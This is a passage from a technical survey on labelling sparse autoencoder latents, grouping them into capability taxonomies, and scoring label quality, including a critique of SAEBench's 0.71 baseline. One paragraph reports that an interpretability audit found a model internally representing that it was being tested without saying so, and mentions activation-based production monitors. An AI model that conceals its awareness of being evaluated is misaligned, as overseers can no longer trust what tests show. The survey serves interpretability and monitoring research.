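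For each latent, an agentic explainer drafts a label, writes texts that should and should not activate the latent if the label is right, checks the activations, and revises the label. One example is SAGE, the 2026 system from which He and colleagues took their generative-accuracy measure.

*ContextBench* (2025) gives some idea of what active searching can find, although it measures activation rather than label quality. It tests EPO, which repeatedly edits a text to raise a latent's activation. EPO almost always found texts that activated the latent more strongly than the top documents from the corpus. It also beat GPT-4o, which was given both those documents and the Neuronpedia label. For one latent, the top documents suggested recent celebrities, but references to famous people from the past produced stronger activations. A label based on the top documents would have been unnecessarily limited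 to recent celebrities.

### Stored labels on Neuronpedia

Many researchers look up their latents on Neuronpedia instead of running a labelling pipeline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took their document-based labels for autoencoder latents from the site, and He and colleagues used its labels as training data. Reusing labels saves money and makes papers easier to compare. The labels are also at least repeatable, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote their own for a sample of 1,080 latents and found that they matched Neuronpedia's. But reused labels have the default explainer's weaknesses, and sometimes the evidence behind them is missing.

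In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) used latents to select training examples for chatbots. They ranked the 65,536 latents of a *Gemma Scope 2* autoencoder by how strongly and consistently each was active on two collections of instructions and answers, and the same four came top for both. Neuronpedia's stored data did not confirm a label for any of the four. Three had no recorded activating text, and one of those three had no label either. The fourth was labelled "numbers after quotes", but its examples showed spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's". The sample is tiny, but these were the latents that mattered most to the study.

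GPT-4o mini labelled one latent in Llama 3.1 8B "terms and phrases related to taxonomy and classification". The latent's Neuronpedia page gives its activation density as 0.009% and describes a sample of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. If the density comes from that sample, the latent was active on about 280 tokens, yet the page shows "No Known Activations" in place of examples. The promoted tokens include "onomic" and "onomies", which could complete "taxonomic" and "taxonomies" but also "economic" and "economies", as well as "imeter" and "arella", which fit neither pair. The page doesn't give enough evidence to tell whether the label is right.

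Missing labels can also distort a taxonomy if they aren't missing at random. Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder from the company Goodfire that has 65,536 latents but came with only 61,521 labels. They suggest that the other labels may be missing because Goodfire removed many latents related to harmful content. If so, a count of harmful capabilities based on the remaining labels would be too low.

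### Token lists and direct translation

The alternative that takes the least compute uses no explainer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, name each latent after the five distinct tokens on which it is most active. This method named 99.0% of the 131,072 latents in their autoencoder. Because the label is only a list of tokens, it can't contain an invented grammatical rule to explain the word "Hates". But the list leaves out context, so the latent for "stop" after "don't" would appear as "stop", and latent 7,041 might be labelled with a list of digits. Someone still has to work out what the tokens have in common before filing the latent under a capability.

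Other methods skip latents and translate a model's activation vectors into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second to rebuild the vector from the description. Both models receive a higher reward when the rebuilt vector is closer to the original. The training doesn't explicitly reward true or readable descriptions, but the Anthropic team found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities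 update*, cautions that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The translations also don't directly replace labels in a taxonomy, because each one describes a single vector at one point in a text, which leaves no fixed set of units to count.

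## How are labelled latents sorted into a capability taxonomy?

A dictionary with 16,384 latents can have nearly as many different labels, which is too many to read as a summary of a model. Researchers shorten the list by sorting the labels into categories. They can fix the categories in advance, ask a language model to propose them, group similar latents and name the groups, or define each category by a measurable test. Two teams that start from the same labels can publish quite different tables of category counts, because the counts also depend on how they assign latents and on what they count.

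### A list fixed in advance

The simplest procedure starts with a written list of categories and their definitions. A language model uses the list to assign each label to a category, and the researchers count the latents in each one. A fixed list makes the counts comparable between models and papers, as long as everyone applies the definitions consistently, but it can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to include.

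In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) use latents to look for weak spots in models and in the benchmarks that test them. For part of this work, they matched latents to existing categories from garak, a toolkit that tests language models for security and safety failures. They excluded garak's jailbreaking tests, leaving 11 of its 33 categories. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro these categories and the dictionary's labels, and asked it to list the most representative latents for each category, up to a maximum number, or leave the category blank if none fitted.

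Gemini found at least one latent for every category in both the Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, but some of the matches are poor. Garak's "donotanswer" category tests whether a model refuses requests it should refuse. One Llama match was "The assistant should reject the user's request on ethical grounds", which fits. Another was "The assistant is transitioning into providing multiple methods or alternatives", which has no obvious connection to refusal. The Gemma matches included "interrogative forms and expressions of uncertainty". A model asked for the best matches will often return something even when the best match is bad, so finding a match for every category is weak evidence that the dictionary has relevant latents for them all.

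### Categories proposed by a language model

If no existing list of categories suits the latents, a language model can write one. Researchers show it a sample of labels, ask for a short list of broader categories, merge any that overlap, and have the model assign every label to a category on the final list. Categories made this way usually fit the data better, but another run may produce different ones.

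Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, used a variant of this method in a system for blocking harmful prompts. Their categories came from labels on the prompts, not from labels on the latents. They trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, using 1,500 harmful prompts, and then sorted the latents as follows:

1. Discard every latent with a mean activation of 0.005 or less. This left 473 active latents.
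2. Show GPT-4.1 the 100 tokens that activate each latent most strongly, and have it separate "junk" latents, which respond to stop words, punctuation or boilerplate, from "rich" ones, which respond to meaningful words. There were 339 junk latents and 134 rich ones.
3. Find the prompts behind each rich latent's ten strongest activations. Each prompt has a narrow label, such as "money laundering" or "cockfighting".
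4. Have GPT-4.1 group the narrow labels into broad categories.
5. File the latent under every category that appears among its prompts.

"Illegal and Dangerous Activities" received 131 of the 134 rich latents. Hate speech received 87, privacy 74, misinformation 70, mental health 34 and "Uncategorized" 27. The counts total 423, or about three categories per latent. Aswal and Hudelot found that every rich latent was strongly active across several categories, and concluded that the latents were still polysemantic.

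The filing rule could produce much of this overlap by itself. Suppose 30% of the prompts belong under illegal activities. Ten prompts drawn at random would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. About 130 of the 134 latents would then be filed in that category even if none of them responded to crime. A category with 10% of the prompts would still contain about 87. The 30% and 10% are invented, but the paper attributes the count of 131 to the large number of narrow labels in that category, which include "climate change" and "gambling". A stricter rule, such as requiring six of the ten prompts to agree, would be much less sensitive to the mix of prompts.

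The category names also vary within the paper. One list has "Illegal Activities and Crime" where the other has "Illegal and Dangerous Activities", and only one of them includes animal abuse. GPT-4.1 may have generated the categories more than once. Anyone who wants to repeat a count needs the exact list and definitions used to produce it.

### Clusters first, names afterwards

In clustering, researchers represent each latent as a vector, group latents with similar vectors, and then name the groups, which become the categories. The vector can be an embedding of the label, which is a numerical summary of its meaning, or the latent's own direction in the decoder.

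Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, built a hierarchical map of latents from embeddings of their labels. They ran 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2, a small open model, and collected the 16 contexts that most strongly activated each of 36,864 latents. GPT-5 mini wrote a label from each set. The HUMAP method then placed the labels on a flat map, with similar ones close together. It also chose representative latents, called landmarks, to make a coarser map above the first. Selecting a landmark shows the latents it represents. The user sets the number of landmarks, and more landmarks give finer groups.

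An analyst looked at the clusters on the coarse map and named each category. The one named "Programming, glyphs, and emojis" contains a latent for type names in C++ graphics code, one for the word "click" in software instructions, and one whose label includes "eyes, dry, nasal" alongside file extensions. The name is broad enough to cover most of the category's contents. If a later table shortened it to "code generation", the count would include many latents for menus and keyboard shortcuts.

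Errors in the labels carry over to the map. The labelling prompt put double angle brackets around each activating token, and several labels in the programming cluster describe these brackets as though they were part of the text. One label mentions interface tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". Marcílio-Jr and Eler also report a small group of latents for placeholder markers and give the brackets as an example. This group is probably at least partly an artefact of the prompt.

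Clustering decoder directions avoids this problem because it doesn't use labels, but it works poorly for latents from different layers. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) explains that each layer's autoencoder learns to reconstruct a different set of vectors, so its directions aren't directly comparable with another layer's. The paper instead represents a latent by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by activation. The distance between two latents is the smallest total movement of weight needed to turn one weighted set into the other, where moving weight between two tokens counts for more when the language model's vectors at those tokens differ more. This measure matched latents across layers more accurately than either decoder directions or a language model did.

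Another option is to make the autoencoder so small that each latent is a category. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They averaged the activation vectors within each sentence of the reasoning and trained autoencoders with only 5 to 50 latents. For each latent, a language model read 100 of the most strongly activating sentences and 100 random ones from the same cluster, then wrote a category title and description.

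Small autoencoders appear to learn much more repeatable latents than large ones. Venhoff and colleagues trained a 15-latent autoencoder five times from different random starting points. On average, 93.3% of latents had a close match in another run, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large autoencoders. This result covers only one configuration. It shows that the latents are stable, but not that a language model would give them the same names each time.

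### Measurable tests

A test with a numerical cutoff removes most of the judgement from assignment. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, built a taxonomy this way for dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Such latents are hard to label because their activating texts have so little in common. The team used autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B from *Gemma Scope* and gave each category its own test:

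| Category | What the test measures | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Above 0.4, positive or negative |
| Context-binding | Share of topic changes in the expected direction when the team steers the model's output with the latent | Above 0.75 |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction that lies where it barely affects the next token directly | Above 0.2 |
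| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens that start with the same character | At least 90% |
| Meaningful-word | How well "noun, verb, adjective or adverb" predicts that the latent is active (0.5 is chance) | Above 0.75 |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity with the direction in which activations vary most | Above 0.75 |

For the position test, the team took 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. At each token, they measured the distance from a point such as the last full stop and the size of the model's activation vector along the latent's direction. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two measures, which is 1 if the tokens are in the same order on both, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The position latents stood out as clear groups of outliers, which is some justification for the 0.4 cutoff, but the paper describes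 its cutoffs only as reasonable choices for illustration.

Sorting by label would probably misfile some latents in the context-binding category. Sun's team had Gemini 2.5 Flash label one of them repeatedly, using five examples from a single context each time, and got labels including the band Greta Van Fleet, totalitarian ideologies, and trauma in children. When the examples came from different contexts, the labels became generic, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". The latent seems to track whichever topic is current, so it has no correct place in a taxonomy of subjects.

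Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and their categories describe the mechanics of text rather than abilities. Nobody has a comparable formula for "instruction following", so capability taxonomies usually rely on a language model to interpret the labels.

Tests are easier to design when people have already annotated the text. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for latents that correspond to nouns, verbs, determiners and other word classes in Llama 3 8B. For each class, they trained a simple classifier to recognise its words from latent activations, and ranked the latents by their weight in the classifier. They then took latents from the top of the ranking until 95% of the words in the class activated at least one of them. Across all classes, this selected 498 of the 131,072 latents,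 and 12% of the selected latents belonged to two or more classes.

On new text, each group was active on nearly all the words in its own class, but it was often active on words from other classes too. The team scored this overlap on a scale where 1 means a word activates only its own class's group and 0.06 means it activates every group equally, and the average was 0.27. So even categories with clear definitions and expert annotation don't divide the latents into separate groups.

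### Assignment rules that change the count

Some latents fit more than one category, and a taxonomy can either count them in each or assign them to one. Sun and colleagues assign each latent to one category, using a fixed order of priority based on how much they trust each test. For example, they rank sentence-tracking well above paragraph-tracking. Latents often pass both of these tests because full stops and line breaks tend to occur together. Suppose 30 latents pass only the sentence test, 20 pass only the paragraph test, and 10 pass both. Giving the sentence test priority puts 40 latents in the sentence category and 20 in the paragraph category, while giving the paragraph test priority puts 30 in each. Counting the shared latents in both categories gives 40 and 30, a total of 70 for only 60 latents.

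A language model that has to pick one category makes the same kind of choice, but usually without a stated order of priority. It might file latent 7,041, the invented example labelled "numbered step-by-step instructions", under "instruction following" because that category comes first in the prompt. A good prompt would state which category to use when two apply.

Allowing latents to be rejected also affects the totals. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) includes this option in its method for finding texts that one language model predicts better than another. Its autoencoder takes word embeddings and the two models' probabilities as input. For each latent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first decides whether the top words form a coherent group, and labels the group only if they do. In a second round, it keeps the label, replaces it or rejects the latent. Tjuatja and Neubig then rewrite inaccurate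 labels by hand and discard latents they can't fix. This makes the remaining groups cleaner, but the final list partly reflects their judgement.

Incoherent latents end up in the vaguest category unless there is an option to reject them. If there is, each category's percentage depends on whether the total includes the rejected latents. For example, the 87 hate-speech latents in *LLMSymGuard* are 65% of the rich latents, 18% of the active ones and 1% of the dictionary.

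Broad definitions also inflate counts. Bohacek and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether each latent was relevant to each benchmark. In the Gemma dictionary, it judged 8.2% of latents relevant to WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, but 53.1% relevant to Natural Questions, which covers general knowledge. Across benchmarks, the share ranged from 4.9% to 34.5% in the Llama dictionary. Almost any topic could come up in a general-knowledge question, so "relevant" excludes little. A category called "factual knowledge" would have the same problem.

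Venhoff and colleagues use a language model to check whether category definitions overlap. The model rates how similar each pair of categories is, and the taxonomy's independence score is the share of pairs rated below 0.5. They average this score with two others, which measure how accurately a language model can sort sentences using the category descriptions and how confident it is that sentences belong in their assigned categories.

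They used the combined score to decide how fine the categories should be. Across nine models, the score rose with the number of categories, but the gains slowed at about 10 to 20. They selected taxonomies with 5 to 15 categories. These cover only steps in reasoning, so a taxonomy of everything a model can do would presumably need more. Finer categories separate abilities that a broad category would group together, but they also leave fewer latents in each category and create more borderline cases.

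### Latents, activation or documents

Most capability tables count latents, giving each the same weight whether it is active on one token in ten or one in a million. The alternatives are to sum activations, so that latents that activate strongly and often count for more, or to count the documents in which at least one latent from the category is active.

Competency gaps, the method from Bohacek and colleagues, use activation. For each latent c and benchmark question i, the method averages the latent's activation over the question's tokens to get s(c, i). A latent's coverage in a benchmark is

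coverage(c) = Σ_i s(c, i) / (the average of this sum over all latents)

so a value of 1 means that the benchmark activates the latent as much as it activates the average latent. The model's performance on the latent is

performance(c) = Σ_i m(i) · s(c, i) / Σ_i s(c, i)

where m(i) is the model's score on question i, from 0 to 1. Suppose a latent has average activations of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on three questions, and the model gets only the first one wrong. Its accuracy is 67%, but its performance on this latent is 0.4, because the latent is most active on the question it missed.

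The team averaged both measures over ten benchmarks to get a profile of Llama 3.1 8B. Coverage was very uneven, and 314 latents, about 1%, were missing altogether. The latents with the highest coverage included one for the start of a new conversation and one labelled "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams". The benchmarks include maths, logic and social reasoning, so it is surprising to find football near the top, and the label may be wrong. Latents also differ in their typical activation size, and a few with large values can dominate a sum.

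Bohacek and colleagues scored the latents first, then used Gemini to help filter and group long lists of them into themes. Performance was highest for latents about loops in code and commitment to help the user, and lowest for some about polite refusals, cooking times and palindromes. The scores were stable across 100 repeats that each dropped a random 20% of the questions, with a standard deviation of 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. The repeats did not test the labels or the grouping.

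The number of weaknesses the method finds is harder to believe. A latent counts as a model gap if performance on it is close to zero. An earlier version of the paper reports over 8,000 gaps for Llama outside garak's categories, and over 10,000 for Gemma, whose dictionary has only about 16,000 latents. Some of these may rest on very few questions, since a latent active on a single question scores zero if the model gets that question wrong. In the same version, the method flagged all 11 of garak's categories for Gemma, so it was bound to recover the nine that garak had found weak.

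Counting documents is less sensitive to activation size, and it measures a more natural quantity, which is how often each kind of text comes up. The result depends heavily on the corpus, and a long document has more chances to activate a latent from each category.

A count of latents has a different weakness, because it tends to rise with the variety of text in a category. Bondielli and colleagues needed few latents for word classes with few members, such as determiners, and more for open classes such as nouns. They attribute this mainly to vocabulary, since a few latents for specific words can cover a small class. A programming category could likewise contain more latents than a translation category because code has more distinct keywords and formats, even if the model is better at translating.

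### How feature splitting raises a count

Splitting happens when a larger dictionary spreads one concept over several narrower latents. The standard example is the base64 latent in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which splits into latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for question marks, full stops and commas. The larger dictionary may then have no latent for punctuation in general, although the language model might still use that concept.

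Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose rebuilding a token's vector takes 3 units along a "Python" direction and 4 units along a "loop" direction at right angles to it. Two separate latents need a total activation of 7, but one "Python loop" latent along the combined direction rebuilds the vector equally well with an activation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the dictionary has room for the extra latent and the combination is common, training favours adding it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, so the split is not evidence that the language model lacks the broader concept.

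The effect on a capability table can be large. Suppose a researcher trains a narrow and a wide dictionary on the same model and sorts a sample of latents from each. In the narrow dictionary, "code generation" has four latents, one each for Python, JavaScript, SQL and HTML. In the wide one it has ten, because the Python and JavaScript latents each split into three and the SQL and HTML latents each split into two. Latents in the other categories don't split.

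| Category | Latents, narrow dictionary | Latents, wide dictionary | Total activation, both | Documents, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 4 (40%) | 10 (62.5%) | 3,000 | 200 |
| Instruction following | 4 (40%) | 4 (25%) | 5,000 | 600 |
| Mathematics | 2 (20%) | 2 (12.5%) | 2,000 | 300 |

Code generation goes from a tie for first place to a clear majority, though the model is the same. Total activation and the number of documents don't change in this example, because the new latents divide up the old ones' activity. On those measures, instruction following is well ahead and code generation is second or last.

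When a real dictionary is enlarged, some of the extra latents split existing concepts and others represent new ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cites a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. Doubling a dictionary from 16,384 latents to 32,768 would therefore add about 10,900 new concepts, which increases the number of concepts by at most about 67%.

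Separating novel latents from refinements of existing ones requires another cutoff. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls a latent in the larger dictionary novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller one is below a threshold, and a refinement otherwise. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also compares each latent with its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary. Some of the latents it calls novel have little in common with that neighbour, but others are cases of splitting, because they cover only part of the neighbour's meaning.

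*A is for Absorption* (2024) tests whether a concept is split across latents by using a classifier limited to k latents. If the classifier becomes much more accurate when allowed one more latent, the concept is probably split. For words that start with "L", accuracy jumped when a second latent was allowed, because one latent covered the capital letter and the other the lower-case letter. For "N", the second latent made little difference. A researcher could use this test to merge split latents before counting them, but it requires examples with known answers, which are easy to get for first letters and much harder to get for "instruction following".

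The same paper studies absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases where a more specific latent activates instead. A latent for words that start with "L" might be inactive on one word that has its own latent. The general latent's label still looks right, but a document count based on it will be too low. Absorption is more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Narrow dictionaries can have the opposite problem, where a single latent merges concepts that often occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls this hedging. If one concept is about code and the other about mathematics, a rule that allows only one category per latent will miss one of them.

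Splitting can also lower the number of latents in a category. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,400 to 524,000 latents to study splitting, and found that latents were active less often in larger dictionaries. If a latent active on 12 documents splits into three latents active on four documents each, a pipeline that requires ten examples per latent will drop all three, and the category will lose one latent instead of gaining two.

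Comparisons between models are safest when their dictionaries have the same width, sparsity and training data. A crosscoder avoids differences in width because both models share one dictionary. But it can still split a concept that is specific to one model into several latents, and each would count as a separate difference.

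## How are labels scored, and which benchmarks exist?

Feature splitting can distort a count of latents even when every label is right. Wrong labels distort it further, so researchers test labels before relying on them, usually with automated scores. Most scores measure how well a scorer can use the label to predict the recorded activations. What counts as a good score depends heavily on the test. On one test, human-written labels have a median score of 0.36, while on another a scorer can reach 0.71 without reading the label.

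### Simulation

OpenAI's 2023 study of neurons introduced simulation scoring. The scorer reads the label and a text, and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations s and the true activations a:

score = Σ (s_t − s̄)(a_t − ā) / √( Σ (s_t − s̄)² × Σ (a_t − ā)² )

Here t runs over the tokens in the test, and s̄ and ā are the averages of s and a. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. The score depends on whether the predictions rise and fall with the true activations, regardless of scale. If the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 4, predictions of 0, 0, 4 and 2 still score 1.

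Paulo and colleagues found a median simulation score of −0.02 for labels assigned at random, 0.29 for labels from Llama 3.1 70B and 0.36 for labels written by people. Even good labels score low because the scorer has to identify exactly which tokens activate the latent and estimate how strong each activation is. For example, one latent in Gemma 2 9B has a label about web addresses that contain query parameters. The label scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer has to predict which parts of each address activate the latent.

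Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that using Llama 70B to score 100,000 latents on 100 texts each costs about $590 by detection and $3,600 by simulation, or $18,700 if the simulation has to predict one token at a time. Researchers have therefore tended to simulate only a few texts per latent, usually a mixture of random texts and those that activate the latent most strongly. That mixture gives the strongest activations more weight than they have in ordinary text.

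### Detection and fuzzing

In detection and fuzzing, the scorer gives yes-or-no answers instead of predicting activations. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the latent, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate it. Using yes-or-no answers loses little information, because a latent is inactive on nearly every token and most of the variation in its activation is between zero and nonzero.

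Suppose latent 7,041 from the earlier examples is active on the numeral that opens an item in a numbered list. Two candidate labels are "numerals" and "numbered lists". The table shows how a sensible scorer would probably answer for four short texts, with the fuzzing highlight in bold.

| Text | Detection: correct answer | "numerals" | "numbered lists" | Fuzzing: correct answer | "numerals" | "numbered lists" |
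|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3.** Knead the dough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7. The tenant pays on **Fridays** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes (wrong) |
| The club won 12 **matches** | No | Yes (wrong) | No | No | No | No |
| The **river** froze overnight | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Score | | 3/4 | 4/4 | | 4/4 | 3/4 |

For a latent that fires on the numerals in numbered lists, the label "numerals" scores lower on detection because it omits the context, while "numbered lists" scores lower on fuzzing because it omits the token. A label that scores well on both tests probably describes both the token and its context. Detection is more relevant to a capability taxonomy, since a category such as "instruction following" describes a kind of text, not a kind of token.

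The gap between scores can be much larger for real labels. Paulo and colleagues report a latent labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information, which is mostly active on "is" in phrases such as "this is needed". The label scores 0.9 on fuzzing, where the "is" is highlighted and fits the label. It scores only 0.43 on detection, which uses whole sentences, because almost every sentence has a linking verb and the label doesn't distinguish the ones that activate the latent.

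Guessing scores 0.5 on both fuzzing and detection, because half the texts in these tests activate the latent. An autoencoder with random weights gets medians of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, so a score near 0.55 is not evidence that a latent is meaningful. The study's highest medians were 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection, for a dictionary of 262,000 latents from Llama 3.1 8B.

### Embedding similarity and purity

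Some scores use a ranking instead of yes-or-no answers. Embedding similarity uses a small text-embedding model to turn the label and each text into vectors, then ranks the texts by how close they are to the label. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen active text ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one, so chance is 0.5. This costs only about $50 per 100,000 latents, but it gives higher scores to labels that share a topic with the text and works badly for latents that respond to grammar. For example, one latent is active on words such as "plus" in "plus installation and construction costs". Its label, about logical operators and conjunctions, scores 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding similarity, because a sentence about building costs doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions.

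Surprisal scoring, a less common related method, measures how much a label helps a language model predict a text, compared with the uninformative label "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should help more with texts that activate the latent than with texts that don't, and the score is again an AUROC.

Across 800 labels, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores and 0.73 with detection scores. Simulation scores had a correlation of only 0.44 with detection scores and 0.28 with embedding similarity scores. A single score therefore measures only part of what makes a label good, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using several.

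Purity reverses the procedure. Instead of predicting activations from a label, a language model judges which texts match the label, and the score measures whether those texts have the highest activations. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, have an evaluating model rate each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the labelled concept. They discard the 1s, sort the remaining texts by activation, and calculate the average precision:

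AP = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) × p_j

At each activation threshold j, recall r_j is the share of matching texts that score above the threshold, and precision p_j is the share of texts above the threshold that match. Suppose six texts are ranked by activation and only the first and third match the label. Precision is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so purity is the average of the two, (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83.

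The purity expected by chance is roughly the share of texts that match the label, not 0.5. When GPT-4o rated texts against existing labels for *Gemma Scope* latents, it gave about 243,000 texts a 0 and about 20,000 a 2, so chance purity would average about 0.07 if the matches were spread evenly over the latents. Neuronpedia's labels had an average purity of 0.60 in a dictionary of 16,000 latents, which is far above chance but looks modest beside a detection score.

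### Intervention scoring

None of these scores says whether a latent affects what the model writes. For that, researchers have to change the latent's activation and examine the output. Paulo and colleagues take 30 prompts per latent and have Gemma 2 9B continue each one twice, once normally and once with the latent strengthened. A second model then estimates how probable the label is as a description of each continuation. The score is the average of

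log p(label | strengthened text) − log p(label | normal text)

An unrelated label should score about 0, since neither text makes the label more likely. The team adjusts the strength of each intervention so that they all change the model's next-token probabilities by a similar amount. Without this control, the easiest way to get a high score would be to push a latent so hard that the model repeats one word.

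Labels describing a latent's effects tended to score slightly higher on this test when labels written from its inputs scored poorly on fuzzing. A low fuzzing score can therefore mean that the latent has a describable role that its input texts don't reveal.

Puri's team use a similar test called faithfulness. They set the latent to several strengths and record the share of continuations that contain the labelled concept. If R₀ is the share with the latent switched off and R_max is the highest share at any strength, then

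faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

with negative values set to 0. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the latent off and 28% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.2. That is close to the typical result. Average faithfulness for *Gemma Scope* latents was between 0.10 and 0.21 with labels written from activating texts, and 0.29 with labels based on the tokens that each latent promotes. Taking the best of several strengths can also produce a small positive score by luck.

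### SAEBench's test and its 0.71 baseline

The scores above depend on which latents, texts and models a researcher chooses. A benchmark fixes these choices so that results from different autoencoders can be compared. The most prominent benchmark for autoencoders is *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). Only one of its eight metrics involves labels. The others measure properties such as how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations and whether it separates related concepts.

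It helps to use several metrics because any single one can mislead. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the variation in the model's activations. Almost all of that variation was along one direction, and the autoencoders left 33% of the variation in other directions unexplained.

SAEBench's label metric is a version of detection. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, who ran the benchmark on 90 autoencoders, describe the details. GPT-4o mini is both explainer and scorer, and the procedure is as follows:

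1. Record activations on 2 million tokens from the Pile, and pick 1,000 latents that are active somewhere in the sample.
2. For each latent, collect 29 windows of 21 tokens. Twelve are centred on its highest peaks. Seven are importance-weighted, meaning drawn from the remaining activations with probability proportional to their size. Ten are random.
3. Give the explainer 15 of these windows, 10 top and 5 importance-weighted, with the active tokens marked. It writes a short label.
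4. Shuffle the other 14 windows (2 top, 2 importance-weighted and 10 random), remove the marks, and give them to the scorer with the label. The scorer lists the windows it expects to be active, or answers "None".
5. Count a window as active if any of its tokens exceeds 1% of the highest activation in the top windows. The score is accuracy, the share of the 14 windows that the scorer got right.

The weakness is in the proportions. If none of the random windows happens to activate the latent, there are 4 active windows and 10 inactive ones. A scorer that answers "None" every time is right about all 10 inactive windows and scores 10/14, or about 0.71. Neither paper gives this baseline, but it follows from the counts, as do the other results here:

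| What the scorer does | Windows right, out of 14 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "None" | 10 | 0.71 |
| Finds all 4 active windows but also picks 4 inactive ones | 10 | 0.71 |
| Finds 2 active windows and picks no inactive ones | 12 | 0.86 |
| Picks 4 windows at random | 8.3 on average | 0.59 |
| Tosses a coin for each window | 7 on average | 0.50 |

A label can score 0.71 here even if the scorer using it finds none of the active windows, so 0.71 is less impressive than it would be with a chance level of 0.5. The same score could also come from a scorer that finds every active window but raises some false alarms. A score of 0.86 could mean that the scorer missed half of the active windows. If the scores are read as progress from 0.71 to 1, an average of 0.80 covers (0.80 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 30% of the distance.

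The baseline also depends on how often the latent is active. If a latent is active on 1% of tokens and its activations are spread evenly, about 19% of random 21-token windows will contain an activation. Roughly two of the ten random windows are then active, and "None" scores 0.58. For a latent active on 10% of tokens, about nine of the ten windows are active, so "None" scores 0.08 and picking every window scores 0.92. Real activations come in clusters, so the true shifts are probably smaller.

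This affects comparisons between dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders and found that label scores generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000. If 80 latents are active per token, the average latent is active on 2% of tokens in the smaller dictionary and 0.12% in the larger one. By the earlier calculation, "None" would score about 0.47 for the average latent in the smaller dictionary and 0.70 in the larger. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the higher baseline rather than better labels.

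The fix needs no new data. A paper can report the share of active windows found and the share of inactive windows correctly left out, or the average of the two. Answering "None" scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5 regardless of how many windows are active.

Even a real gain in label scores may not make a dictionary better for counting capabilities. In most of the designs that Karvonen and colleagues tested, larger dictionaries were worse at keeping concepts separate and had more absorption. Label scores are also only weakly related to how useful the latents are for steering, which means changing the model's output by strengthening a latent. Wang and colleagues measured a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30 between label scores and steering usefulness across their 90 autoencoders. Ignoring ties, this means that the autoencoder with the higher label score in a pair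 also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Other benchmarks and toolkits

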